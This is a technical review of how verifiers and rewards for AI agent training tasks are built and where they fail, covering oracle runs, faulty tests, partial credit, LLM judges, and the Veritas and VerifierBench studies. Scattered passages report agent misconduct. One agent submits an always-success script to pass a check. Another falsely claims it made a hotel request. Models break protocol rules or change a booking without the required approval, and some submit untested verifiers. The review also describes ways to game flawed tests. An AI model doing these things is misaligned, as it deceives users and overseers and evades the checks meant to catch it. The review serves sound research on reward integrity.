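Shen and colleagues describe an oracle run as confirmation that the task is solvable and the verifier correct. One of their own tasks shows that the second part doesn't follow. The task asks for a shell script that packs each project in a directory into a zip archive and writes a report in JSON. The instruction lists what the report should contain, including counts of archived and skipped projects and an entry for each archive with its name, size and status. It doesn't name the JSON keys or say which word should mark a success. The tests require exact strings for all of these:

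| Item in the report | Required by the tests | Written by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the number archived | `archived_successfully` | `successfully_archived` |
| Key for the number skipped | `skipped_oversized` | `skipped` |
| Status of an archive | `ok` | `success` or `archived` |
| Name of an archive | `cli-tool.zip` | `cli-tool` |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the task five times. Every attempt failed the same two tests with identical error messages, and most passed all the others. The oracle run had not revealed a problem because one agent had written both the solution and the tests, using the same four strings in each. That run showed that the solution and tests agree, but it could not show whether the instruction contains what a solver needs, because the solution script never reads the instruction.

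The tests also check for keys such as `size_bytes`, which the instruction doesn't specify either. Shen and colleagues don't list these among the mismatches, presumably because solvers tend to guess them. Whether an unstated convention ruins a task therefore depends partly on how likely the solver is to guess it. Claude Opus 4.6 generated SETA's tasks, and GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, attempted this one. A solver that tends to choose the same names as Claude might have matched more of the expected strings and made the task look sound.

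Shen and colleagues first asked the agent that built a task to check its instruction for ambiguity, but this consistently failed. They attribute the failure to the agent having just written the solution and the tests, which made its own conventions look obvious. They caught the problem in the archive task only because a separate model reviews the rollouts whenever every attempt at a task fails.

### References that give wrong answers

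Some verifiers run the agent's program and a reference program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Papers often call this reference program an oracle too, but unlike `solve.sh`, it is part of the verifier and defines the correct answer each time the tests run. If the tests trigger a bug in it, the agent's program must produce the same wrong output to pass.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports faulty reference solutions in TMax, a collection of more than 14,000 synthetic terminal tasks. One task asks for a C program that uses binary search to find the latest frame in a video at or before a given time. Binary search repeatedly halves the part of a list still to be searched, which works only if the list is sorted. The video format stores its data in the order in which a player must decode it, which differs from the order in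 which the frames appear on screen. The reference program runs binary search on the timestamps in stored order without sorting them, so it can return the wrong frame.

The agent noticed that the list had to be sorted and sorted it. For the query 2.6755, the latest earlier timestamp is 2.6, and that frame's data has size 120. The agent's program returned 120, but the reference program returned 97, so the agent received a reward of 0 for a correct program. An oracle run might not have caught the error, since a stored solution that also skipped the sorting would have matched the reference program and passed.

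In the second case, the error favors the agent. The task supplies an old program that checks whether a software version satisfies a condition such as "at least 1.0.0". The agent must work out how the program behaves and write a replacement in Bash that handles comparisons, Boolean operators and parentheses. The old program reported success every time the agent ran it, even when the agent tested whether version 0.9.0 is at least 1.0.0. The agent concluded that the program always returns success, submitted a script that does the same, and earned a reward of 1.

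Yao and colleagues count this as a false positive because the script doesn't compare versions at all. The agent has a partial defense, though, because its script reproduces the old program's behavior, as the instruction required. The fault in that program made this requirement incompatible with another one in the instruction, and the verifier checked only one of the two.

This task can pass both basic runs. The verifier fails the untouched workspace because it has no replacement script, then passes any solution that always returns success. Checking that the reference program's output changes when its inputs vary would expose the fault. Li and colleagues already require this of the scientific software they build tasks from. The check would not catch the faulty video program, whose answers vary and are only sometimes wrong.

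A stored number can be wrong as well. Another TMax task gives a formula, $p = (1 - e^{-x})\,p_{\text{prior}}$, and asks for the result to six decimal places. For $x = 2.99$ and $p_{\text{prior}} = 0.7$, the correct value is 0.664799, but the tests accept only values within a narrow tolerance of 0.664815. An oracle run would have caught this error if the solution computed the formula and didn't copy the number from the tests.

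### References that fail in a new setup

A reference solution that passed when its author finished the task may fail on someone else's machines. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they needed trustworthy verdicts from existing benchmarks to compare with those of model-written verifiers. Before using a task, they ran its reference solution against its official tests in their own setup.

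On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed the task's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. Another 10 tasks gave no verdict and one container didn't build, so the solution passed on half of the benchmark. On TB-Science, a related set of 70 research tasks, the solution reached full marks on only 40, and one of those later failed to build. But on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the merged fix passed in all three runs.

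Zhang and colleagues call these cases "staging failures" and don't count them as defects in the benchmarks. This is fair, since the same tasks may work in the setup they were written for. An oracle run tests a task together with the machines, network and time limits used to run it, so these failures don't show that a third of Terminal-Bench is broken. Zhang and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause, but plausible causes include less memory, a slower processor, a download that no longer works and a package that has changed since the author built the container.

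For training, it matters little whether the task or the setup is at fault. If the stored solution can't earn the reward on the training machines, a correct rollout may not earn it either. Developers should therefore repeat the oracle run there. For one set of its software tasks, Reflection requires three successful validation runs under the same resource limits as in training. Shi and colleagues save downloaded files inside the task so that the verifier doesn't depend on the network, which removes one possible cause of failure.

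### Sampled solutions in place of a stored one

Some pipelines don't write a reference solution. Instead, they have a strong model attempt the finished task and keep the task if an attempt passes. Like a reference solution, a successful attempt shows that the tests can be passed. Unlike an oracle run, it also shows that a solver can pass them given only the instruction and the workspace. The archive task passed its oracle run but would have failed this filter with GPT-5.4 as the solver and five attempts.

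Endless Terminals is an early example of filtering tasks with a solver model instead of a reference solution. Its solver was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Gandhi and colleagues report that o3 solved roughly half of the surviving tasks in all 16 attempts. The filter also removes tasks that require an impossible file, which makes up for the missing oracle run.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer solver and a single attempt per task. It reconstructs workspaces from recordings of earlier agent sessions and has a model propose new tasks in them. An agent writes the tests inside the container, and Qwen3.7-Max attempts the task. If every test passes, the rollout becomes training data. The solver passed 72.3% of single-workspace tasks, which left about 25,400 of 35,100 rollouts. It passed 49.2% of tasks that require the agent to carry a capability from one codebase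 to another, which left about 3,500 of 7,100 rollouts.

The weakness of this filter is that it can't tell an impossible task from a hard one. If the solver succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that a task survives $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The three columns below correspond to the number of attempts in Terminal-Universe, in a filter that Yao and colleagues applied to TMax, and in Endless Terminals:

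| Solver's success rate | Kept after 1 attempt | Kept after 2 | Kept after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | over 99% |

With 16 attempts, the filter keeps nearly every task that the solver solves 20% of the time. It loses almost half of those solved 5% of the time and 85% of those solved 1% of the time. Keeping 95% of the tasks solved 1% of the time would take about 300 attempts per task. Sixteen failures in a row are also weak evidence that a task is impossible. At the 95% confidence level, they rule out only success rates above 17%, and two failures rule out only rates above 78%.

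The surviving collection is therefore easier than the one the pipeline generated. In Terminal-Universe, tasks that span two codebases made up about 17% of attempted tasks but 12% of the rollouts that passed. Some of the lost tasks may have had faulty tests, but we can't tell from the counts which were faulty and which were merely difficult. Yao and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. An audit left them with about 5,150 TMax tasks, and filtering these with two attempts by GPT-5.4 left roughly 3,500. They describe the discarded tasks as either too difficult or incompatible with their infrastructure.

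How much this loss matters depends on the model being trained. A task that a strong solver completes once in a hundred attempts would give a weaker model almost no successes to learn from, so discarding it does little harm. The loss matters more when the aim is to train a model beyond the solver's ability. A stored solution lets a pipeline keep tasks that no available model can solve. RST relied on this, since a filter based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have removed the great majority of its last-round tasks, both sound and broken. A stronger solver reduces the loss because it raises $p$ for difficult tasks, while $p$ stays at zero for impossible ones.

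The filter is also more likely to keep tasks with lenient verifiers. A rollout passes if the tests accept it, even if the work is wrong, so the task with the version checker that always reports success would survive easily. A pass may also be weaker evidence that the instruction is complete when the same model writes the tests and solves the task. In Terminal-Universe, Qwen3.7-Max fills every role, from proposing tasks to writing tests and solving them. The solver doesn't see the test-writer's reasoning, but the two may share tendencies, such as a preference for certain key names, so the solver could guess names that the instruction omits.

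Reflection combines the two methods for its terminal tasks. Its report calls oracle scripts "necessary but not sufficient", because they may not follow the paths that an agent would take and can hide problems in the agent's environment. Reflection therefore gives the tasks that pass the repeated oracle and no-op runs to a strong model, and discards any that the model fails to solve within a set number of attempts. A judge model examines the successful rollouts for cheating and for faults such as missing tools. Reflection acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible, and it accepts losing some sound tasks to keep the filter practical.

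## How the verifier judges the outcome

A verifier usually inspects the final state and ignores the commands that led to it, so `grep` and a Python script both pass on the log task. Shi and colleagues also have the verifier ignore intermediate files, since another correct solution may never create them.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), which builds long terminal tasks out of segments, also queries the running system with the system's own tools instead of looking for a particular setting. Its checks confirm that a client program gets an answer from a service, that the software's validator accepts the configuration, or that a database query returns the right rows. An administrator can often repair a service in several places, and a test that searched one file for one setting would reject the other repairs. Any path, port or account name that a check relies on must appear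 word for word in the instruction.

An agent's account of its work is weak evidence. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes an agent that told a traveler it had added a request for a quiet room when the booking's special-requests field was still empty. Even a selection visible on a web page may not count. In one task from *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle interface components, the agent must filter a table of invoices to show late payments in euros, and its selections count only after it presses that table's Apply button. Each *ComponentBench* task file also lists wrong states close to the correct one that must not pass.

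### Rules about method

A verifier that checks only the outcome can miss violations of rules about method. If the instruction for the log task prohibited text editors, `report.json` would look the same whether or not the agent had used one. *Beyond Task Completion* uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct final state that an agent reached by breaking a mandatory rule. It also points out that a 20-turn conversation scores the same as a three-turn one, although it takes more of the user's time.

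*Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for rule violations in τ²-bench runs with perfect scores. The benchmark's protocol forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude did both in 128 of 140 runs. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, so the final state did not show that the call was missing. Skipping the calculator could produce a wrong total in another run.

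A verifier can still enforce a rule about method if breaking the rule leaves a record. In one ThinkingBox task, a traveler wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The booking should end up unchanged, so checking the records catches the violation. Kundu and Milletari then used this kind of check as the reward for 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Afterwards, the model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of the benchmark's 507 tasks that it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

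### Which evidence the verifier reads

On Terminal-Bench the verifier has only the files the agent left behind. On SWE-bench it has the patched code, and on τ²-bench it has the message log and the database before and after the run.

The earlier copy of the database matters because a final state alone doesn't show what the agent changed. If a customer asks to cancel one of three orders, the verifier should confirm that the other two are as they were. The agent's messages matter when the task asks for information, since an answer to a customer may leave no trace in the database. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, use all three kinds of evidence. Their pipeline, WildAWM, creates tasks that combine websites, tools and a terminal. Each verifier is a checklist of $N$ criteria, and its verdict $V$ is their product:

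$$V = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_N$$

Each $v_i$ depends on the initial state, the final state and the agent's final answer. It is 1 if its criterion holds and 0 otherwise, so one failed criterion makes the product 0.

### Where the expected value comes from

The log task's test stores the number 17. It could instead count the lines itself:

```python
def test_error_count():
    with open("/tests/app.log") as log:
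        expected = sum("ERROR" in line for line in log)
    assert json.load(open(REPORT))["error_count"] == expected
```

This version can't contain a miscounted number. It reads a clean copy of the log from the test folder, which Harbor adds after the agent stops. If it read `/home/user/app.log` instead, an agent could delete every ERROR line, report 0 and pass. But recomputing the answer puts a second solution in the verifier, which can have its own bugs, as the video program in TMax did.

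A verifier can also create inputs whose correct answer is known in advance. In one TB-Science task, the agent writes a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The workspace starts with a placeholder that always returns the plate's center. Zhang and colleagues compare two model-written verifiers for this task. One ran the program on signals from the healthy plate, for which no location is correct, and checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The other altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder was 5.7 cm off at the first point and failed, while the reference solution passed.

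### How close the match must be

An exact match suits a count. In Python, the comparison with 17 accepts the JSON values `17` and `17.0` but rejects `"17"`, which is text. Rejecting text is defensible here because the instruction asks for a number. Measurements need a tolerance. The official test for the damaged plate allows an error of 2 cm, about the diameter of one sensor. For a list whose order doesn't matter, the verifier can sort both lists before comparing them. It can also compare them as sets, but sets ignore repetition, so a report that names the same file twice would pass.

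When a task has several correct answers, the verifier can test a property they all share, such as whether a server returns the right page. Another option is to narrow the instruction until only one answer is correct. One WildAWM task asks for a surge protector, and two products in the shop have the same outlets, surge rating and cord length. The instruction therefore specifies the one with a white body and a digital display. The agent has to look at the product photos to identify it, and the verifier only needs to check for that product in the shopping cart.

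### Binary and partial credit

On hard tasks, an all-or-nothing, or binary, reward often leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The partial credit that Shen and colleagues use in SETA, which raised the share of tasks with usable variation from 49% to 86%, follows this formula:

$$r = \frac{k}{n} + 0.2 \cdot [k = n]$$

Here $k$ is the number of tests passed, $n$ is the total, and the bracket equals 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. With eight tests, passing seven earns 7/8 = 0.875 and passing all eight earns 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The eighth pass therefore adds 0.325, while each earlier pass adds 0.125.

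WildAWM gives much less for unfinished work. Its reward, for rollouts without formatting errors, is

$$r = \min\left\{1,\; V + \frac{0.1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right\},$$

so meeting seven of eight criteria earns 0.0875 and meeting all eight earns 1. The difference matters when a group contains both finished and nearly finished work. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, one passes all eight tests, four pass seven and three pass none:

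| Tests passed | Rollouts | SETA reward | SETA advantage | WildAWM reward | WildAWM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.2 | +1.31 | 1 | +2.62 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.875 | +0.62 | 0.0875 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.26 | 0 | −0.53 |

SETA's formula makes the four nearly finished rollouts more likely, while WildAWM's makes them less likely. SETA's choice helps if those rollouts are a step toward the full solution, but hurts if the eighth test is the one that checks the actual answer. Even WildAWM's small amount of partial credit seems to help. When Wang and colleagues removed it, their larger model's average score across eight benchmarks fell from 53.42 to 51.17.

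Partial credit also gives a single bad test more influence. Suppose four of eight rollouts on the log task write an empty report and the other four write nothing. Under a binary reward, all eight earn 0 and the model doesn't change. Under SETA's formula, the empty reports earn 0.5 for passing `test_report_exists`. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if half the group had solved the task. The update teaches the model to write empty reports. A test for a key name that the instruction omits would reward lucky guesses in the same way. But a test that every rollout fails lowers all the rewards equally, so its only effect is to prevent any rollout from earning the bonus.

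Shen and colleagues argue that their formula is justified if every test checks a goal stated in the instruction. They use self-review and the judge model that examines tasks on which every rollout failed to remove tests that don't meet this condition. But if one rollout in eight happens to guess a key name that the instruction doesn't state, the task never reaches that judge.

### Code that gathers evidence for a language model

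In Agent World Model, the pipeline that builds business software around a database, a language model, GPT-5, makes the final judgment. It reads the code's report of database changes, written criteria for success and failure, and the agent's whole trajectory, then returns one of four verdicts. "Completed" scores 1, "partially completed" scores 0.1, and "agent error" and "environment error" score 0.

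Wang and colleagues argue against relying on code alone because generated software is unreliable. When they had two language models inspect 100 of their environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. A tool may time out or update only some of the records it should, and strict code then blames the agent. They illustrate the argument with three cases:

- An agent retrieves the bid history of an auction item and summarizes it. Code can confirm the figures, and the judge agrees.
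- An agent tries to create a routine, and the database looks the same before and after. Code that expects a change reports a failure. The trajectory shows that the request had succeeded without needing a change, so the judge marks the task completed.
- A misleading tool error leads an agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeds, so a judge that saw only the trajectory could be fooled. The database query shows that the intended event is unchanged.

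To compare the methods, they trained models of three sizes with each kind of reward. The table gives scores on BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, and first-attempt success rates on τ²-bench:

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Judge only | Code only | Code and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.83 | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.25 | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |
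| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.44 | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.69 | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |

The combined reward is best in every row. But it also gave 0.1 for partial completion, while the code-only reward was either 1 or 0, so some of the gain may come from partial credit rather than from the judge.

A judge also makes the reward less repeatable. Wang and colleagues had three models judge the same 100 trajectories five times each. The five verdicts differed on 9.2% of trajectories for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for an open-weight Qwen model. They did not run this test on GPT-5, which supplied the rewards in training. A judge that gives the same verdict all five times can still be wrong. The cost of judging is modest, at about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts.

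WildAWM, a later project with several of the same authors, returns to code alone for the training reward but uses additional judges while building the tasks. Agents attempt each new task six times, and three judges assess every attempt: the generated code, a language model that reads the trajectory, and an agent that inspects the initial and final environments. If the judges disagree on any attempt, the pipeline sends the task back for revision. Using an agent as a judge is expensive, but the pipeline does so only during construction, not on every training rollout.

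WildAWM's finished verifiers agreed with the majority of several agent judges on 95% of 100 sampled rollouts. This is partly due to selection, since the pipeline had already discarded tasks on which code and judges disagreed. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks made without the agreement rule. Its average score on four benchmarks was 22.25 before training and 22.56 after, compared with 31.86 when the tasks were made with the full set of checks. Together, the two projects suggest that including a judge in the reward is most useful where nobody has tested the environment and its code this thoroughly.

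### Writing a verifier without a reference solution

Many requests from real users come without tests or a stored solution. Veritas, by Zhang and colleagues, has a coding agent write a verifier from the instruction and the initial workspace, without access to a reference solution, official tests or any attempt at the task. Veritas adds an evidence header, a library of domain rules and a set of authoring rules to an ordinary coding agent.

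The evidence header lists what the verifier can read when it runs. The agent needs this list because it writes the verifier in a workspace where nobody has done the task yet. Every check must be based on listed evidence. The agent must leave a requirement unchecked if no evidence can show whether it was met. When the state and the conversation are both relevant to a requirement, the verifier judges the requirement by the state.

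One banking task shows the effect of that last rule. A correct run verifies a customer's identity, which creates a database record, and then submits a card application. Zhang and colleagues removed the verification call from such a run and left the rest of the conversation intact. A verifier from OpenCode, the coding agent that Veritas builds on, accepted the altered run because the customer had given her date of birth in the chat. The Veritas verifier checked for the database record and rejected the run because the record was missing.

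The library holds 19,603 rules for finance, law, airlines and banking, and the agent consults it only if the verifier will be given the conversation. In one airline task, a customer with silver membership asks for her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy ticket. Plain Claude Code found no bags on any existing basic-economy booking, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a verifier that rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the library, it found that silver members get two free bags in economy and correctly inferred one for basic economy. However, the rule came from another task in the same benchmark, so this success is weak evidence about domains without such a library.

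The agent gets the same nine authoring rules for every benchmark. It must check observable results rather than the method, reject runs that do nothing or only claim success, and accept correct work in any equivalent form. One rule is to use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and to require exact equality only for fields that the task explicitly says must match. Other rules cover delivery, such as confirming that the finished file loads.

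### How well Veritas agrees with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues ran each verifier on a set of attempts and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's official verifier. Most of the attempts were constructed, for example by running the reference solution, cutting it short or corrupting an output file. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two unrelated verifiers would produce by luck:

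$$\kappa = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $m$ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and $c$ is the share expected to match if the two verdicts were unrelated. If the new verifier passes a share $x$ of the attempts and the official one passes a share $y$, then $c = xy + (1-x)(1-y)$. Suppose a third of the attempts are correct and a verifier rejects everything. It matches the official verdict two-thirds of the time, but $c$ is also two-thirds, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one, which penalizes verifiers that crash or are never produced.

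They compared Veritas with seven plain harnesses, the programs that run a model as an agent and give it tools. All eight used the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Plain OpenCode | Best plain harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) |
| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex) |
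| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) |

Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best rival is small. On τ²-bench, it beat plain Claude Code by 0.061, less than the 0.083 difference between two runs of plain Claude Code. Its lead over OpenCode on the same benchmark, 0.224, is much larger than this noise. Veritas and plain Claude Code use the same underlying agent, so their results differ mostly because of the added instructions. The benefit doesn't extend to every model. With GPT-5.6-sol, plain Codex did better than Veritas on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science.

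The authoring rules matter most. Without them, Veritas's score on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, far below plain OpenCode, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Even with the rules, the main fault of Veritas's verifiers is that they are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected the untouched workspace on 97% of tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%. Official verifiers more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work.

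Some of Veritas's successes come from checking less. One Terminal-Bench task is to find which positions in a protein sequence have an unnamed feature. The feature occurs only at cysteines (a protein building block), and only at some of them. Verifiers from two other harnesses relied on a wrong guess at the exact answer, so they rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifiers accepted it because they checked only the format and that every listed position was a cysteine. They would also accept an answer that lists every cysteine. The comparison didn't expose this weakness because all its wrong attempts had missing or visibly damaged answer files.

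### VerifierBench

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) test the same skill more severely in *VerifierBench*. Several of them also worked on Veritas, so the two projects are not independent. The benchmark has 222 tasks: 95 involve checking tool calls, 80 involve checking interactions or the state they leave, and 47 involve checking code changes. For each task, a model writes one verifier, which then judges a hidden set of attempts. The 4,993 attempts consist of 222 reference solutions, 1,344 other valid solutions, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 deliberate attacks on the verifier.

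Yin and colleagues first audited the official verifiers and their own test cases. They replayed every case, repeated the runs to see whether verdicts changed, traced each recorded verdict to its inputs, and looked for identical evidence with opposite labels. They also confirmed that the cases would expose a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution. They then altered individual checks in the official verifiers and required at least one case to catch each change. The audit removed 45 of 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, mostly because a parser counted skipped tests as passes. VerifierBench therefore contains no Terminal-Bench tasks, so its results apply to terminal work only by analogy.

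The score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0. These are five of the 19 models, all run in the pi harness:

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
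| GLM-5.2 | 68.1% | 80.8% | 48.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

GPT-6-astra had the highest score and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini the lowest. Every model was better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. The gap was widest on tasks that check interactions or state, where the models' verifiers accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions, compared with 79.2% on tool calls. More reasoning didn't help much. Changing GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score by 0.5 points in one harness and lowered it by 1.3 in another.

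A few verifiers produce most of the false rejections. In the records of nine models, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task, including the reference solution. A pipeline that has a reference solution could catch each of these verifiers with one oracle run. The remaining false rejections are harder to find because their verifiers accept some correct solutions and reject others.

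Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty verifiers to checks that the task didn't justify. In one banking task, the verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless, permitted query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In a retail task, the verifier identified office items by keyword and missed the headphones. The models had tested their verifiers before submitting them, but in eight of the 16 cases they tried only solutions that the unjustified check happened to allow. In the other eight, no correct solution passed, but the models submitted the verifiers anyway and acknowledged that their testing was incomplete. Yin and colleagues suggest testing each check with one solution that differs in a way the task permits and another that violates a requirement, but they have not measured whether this produces better verifiers.

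## Tests that reject correct work, including checks for files that do not exist

Faulty verifiers are common in the task collections that researchers already use for training. Yao and colleagues audited three public collections of terminal tasks for RIVER, their recipe for training on filtered environments. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each task's instruction, its tests, and its Dockerfile with any bundled data. It ran nothing. It had to judge whether a competent agent that followed the instruction faithfully could understand the task and pass the tests, and then choose one of eight verdicts:

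| Verdict | Meaning | Usual error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | clear instruction, and tests that check the real result | none |
| Verifier too weak | invented output of the right shape would pass | false positive |
| Answer leak | the instruction or a file in the workspace contains the answer | false positive |
| Instruction–verifier mismatch | the tests contradict the instruction or require something it doesn't imply | false negative |
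| Instruction–environment mismatch | the task refers to files, programs or services that the workspace lacks | false negative |
| Ambiguous instruction | two reasonable readings give different results, and the tests accept one | false negative |
| Trivial task | there is no real work to do | none |
| Other | for example, tests that crash or a service that never starts | either |

The three collections differ in origin. A model wrote the tasks in TMax and TermiGen from lists of domains and skills, while TerminalTraj's tasks come from existing code repositories. In all three, most tasks had at least one defect:

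| Collection | Clean | Verifier too weak | Other six verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |

Weak tests are the most frequent defect, so false positives probably outnumber false negatives. But these figures understate how many tests reject correct work, because the audit gives each task only one verdict. If a test file is too lenient in one place and too strict in another, the audit counts only one fault.

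The audit's "clean" label is much less reliable than its defect labels. Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 TMax tasks, 15 from each of GPT-5.4's eight verdicts, without seeing those verdicts. Claude found a defect in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labeled defective, but labeled only 6 of the 15 "clean" tasks clean. At those rates, Claude would label only about 21% of the whole TMax collection clean (0.358 × 6/15 + 0.642 × 11/105). This estimate is rough, since the small number of clean tasks in the sample alone allows anything from 13% to 31%. The two models chose the same verdict on just 22.5% of the tasks, partly because one task can have several faults. Neither model ran anything, so both could have missed the same problem or flagged a harmless one.

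Running verifiers on known solutions measures their strictness more directly. Zhang and colleagues compared ten agent setups that wrote verifiers for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, all using the model GLM-5.2. Depending on the setup, the verifiers accepted between 30% and 52% of the reference solutions. Some solutions counted as rejected only because the verifier crashed or was missing. That can't explain most of the rejections, because Veritas accepted only 45% of the solutions even though just 7 of its 189 attempts ended without a verdict.

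Tests that people write can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024 and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening eliminated 68.3% of the tasks for this and other reasons, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. Even so, OpenAI reported in 2026 that many of the Verified tests it had audited rejected correct solutions.

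### How a test comes to check for something that isn't there

A test can depend on a file that the setup never creates. In TMax's `task_000051`, an agent must, among other things, write a program that validates JSON Web Tokens, the signed strings that many web services use to identify users. The tests compare this program with a reference program on random inputs, and they require the reference to be at `/app/reference_validator_oracle.py`. Yao and colleagues found that neither the container definition nor the setup script creates that file, so an agent can do everything the instruction asks and still fail. It could pass only by creating the file itself, for instance as a copy of its own program, and passing that way would not show that the program is correct.

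In the same task, the instruction also tells the agent to audit the source code in `/home/user/service/`, but the setup only creates an empty folder there. The audio file is where the instruction says it is.

`task_000051` could pass TMax's validation because the only step was to build the container image, which succeeds even if a file that only the tests need is missing. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that first draws random values for nine properties of a task, including its domain, type of input file and kind of verifier. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the instruction, Dockerfile, source files and tests. `task_000051` uses one of the five kinds of verifier, a comparison with a reference program, which works only if that program exists when the tests run.

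Ivison and colleagues chose not to have a strong model attempt each task, which would have been more expensive. They relied on training to filter the tasks instead, since their training system makes 32 attempts at a task and discards all 32 if they all fail. For `task_000051`, this would keep the impossible test from affecting the model, but it would waste 32 attempts each time the task came up. The task would also stay in the released collection.

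Ivison and colleagues at first described groups with no success as relatively rare, which they took as a sign that most tasks had valid answers. Their revised paper reports that their 9-billion-parameter model solved only about 60% of the tasks it sampled during training. They kept the other 40% because many of those tasks may be sound but too hard for a model of that size. The filter cannot separate such tasks from ones like `task_000051`. For the revised collection, they had GPT-5.6 Sol label the original tasks with the eight verdicts from RIVER and repair the three most common kinds of defect.

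Another route is a test that looks for the agent's output under a name the instruction never gave. Suppose an early draft of the log-counting task asked for `summary.json`, and a later step changed the name in the instruction to `report.json`. If nobody updated the tests, they would still begin with:

```python
REPORT = "/home/user/summary.json"
```

An agent that follows the instruction never creates this file, so it fails both tests. If the reference solution, `solve.sh`, writes `report.json`, the oracle run also fails and exposes the mismatch. If `solve.sh` uses the old name, the oracle run passes, and the mistake shows only when someone compares the tests with the instruction or when agents attempt the task. SETA's archive task had this second kind of fault, except that the mismatch was in JSON keys rather than a filename.

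In the third case, the file exists but the test can't access it. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent writing a verifier explores its workspace and assumes the verifier will have access to the same things. But the verifier runs later, often with access to less. If Harbor runs the tests in a separate container and `task.toml` doesn't list `report.json` among the files to copy there, `test_report_exists` fails even when the agent solving the task wrote a correct report.

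The evidence header in Veritas is meant to prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues removed it on SWE-bench Verified, the number of attempts that got no verdict rose from 15 to 46 out of 435. Among attempts that got a verdict, agreement with the official verdicts hardly changed (a kappa of 0.807 with the header and 0.779 without). The header therefore seems to help mainly by making verifiers more likely to run. A verdict can be missing because the verifier reads an input it won't be given, but there can be other reasons, and the experiment doesn't count them separately.

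All three routes exist because a model writes the tests from a description of the workspace, and nobody compares the tests with the workspace that will exist when they run. The description might be a plan, an earlier draft or another stage's report of what it built.

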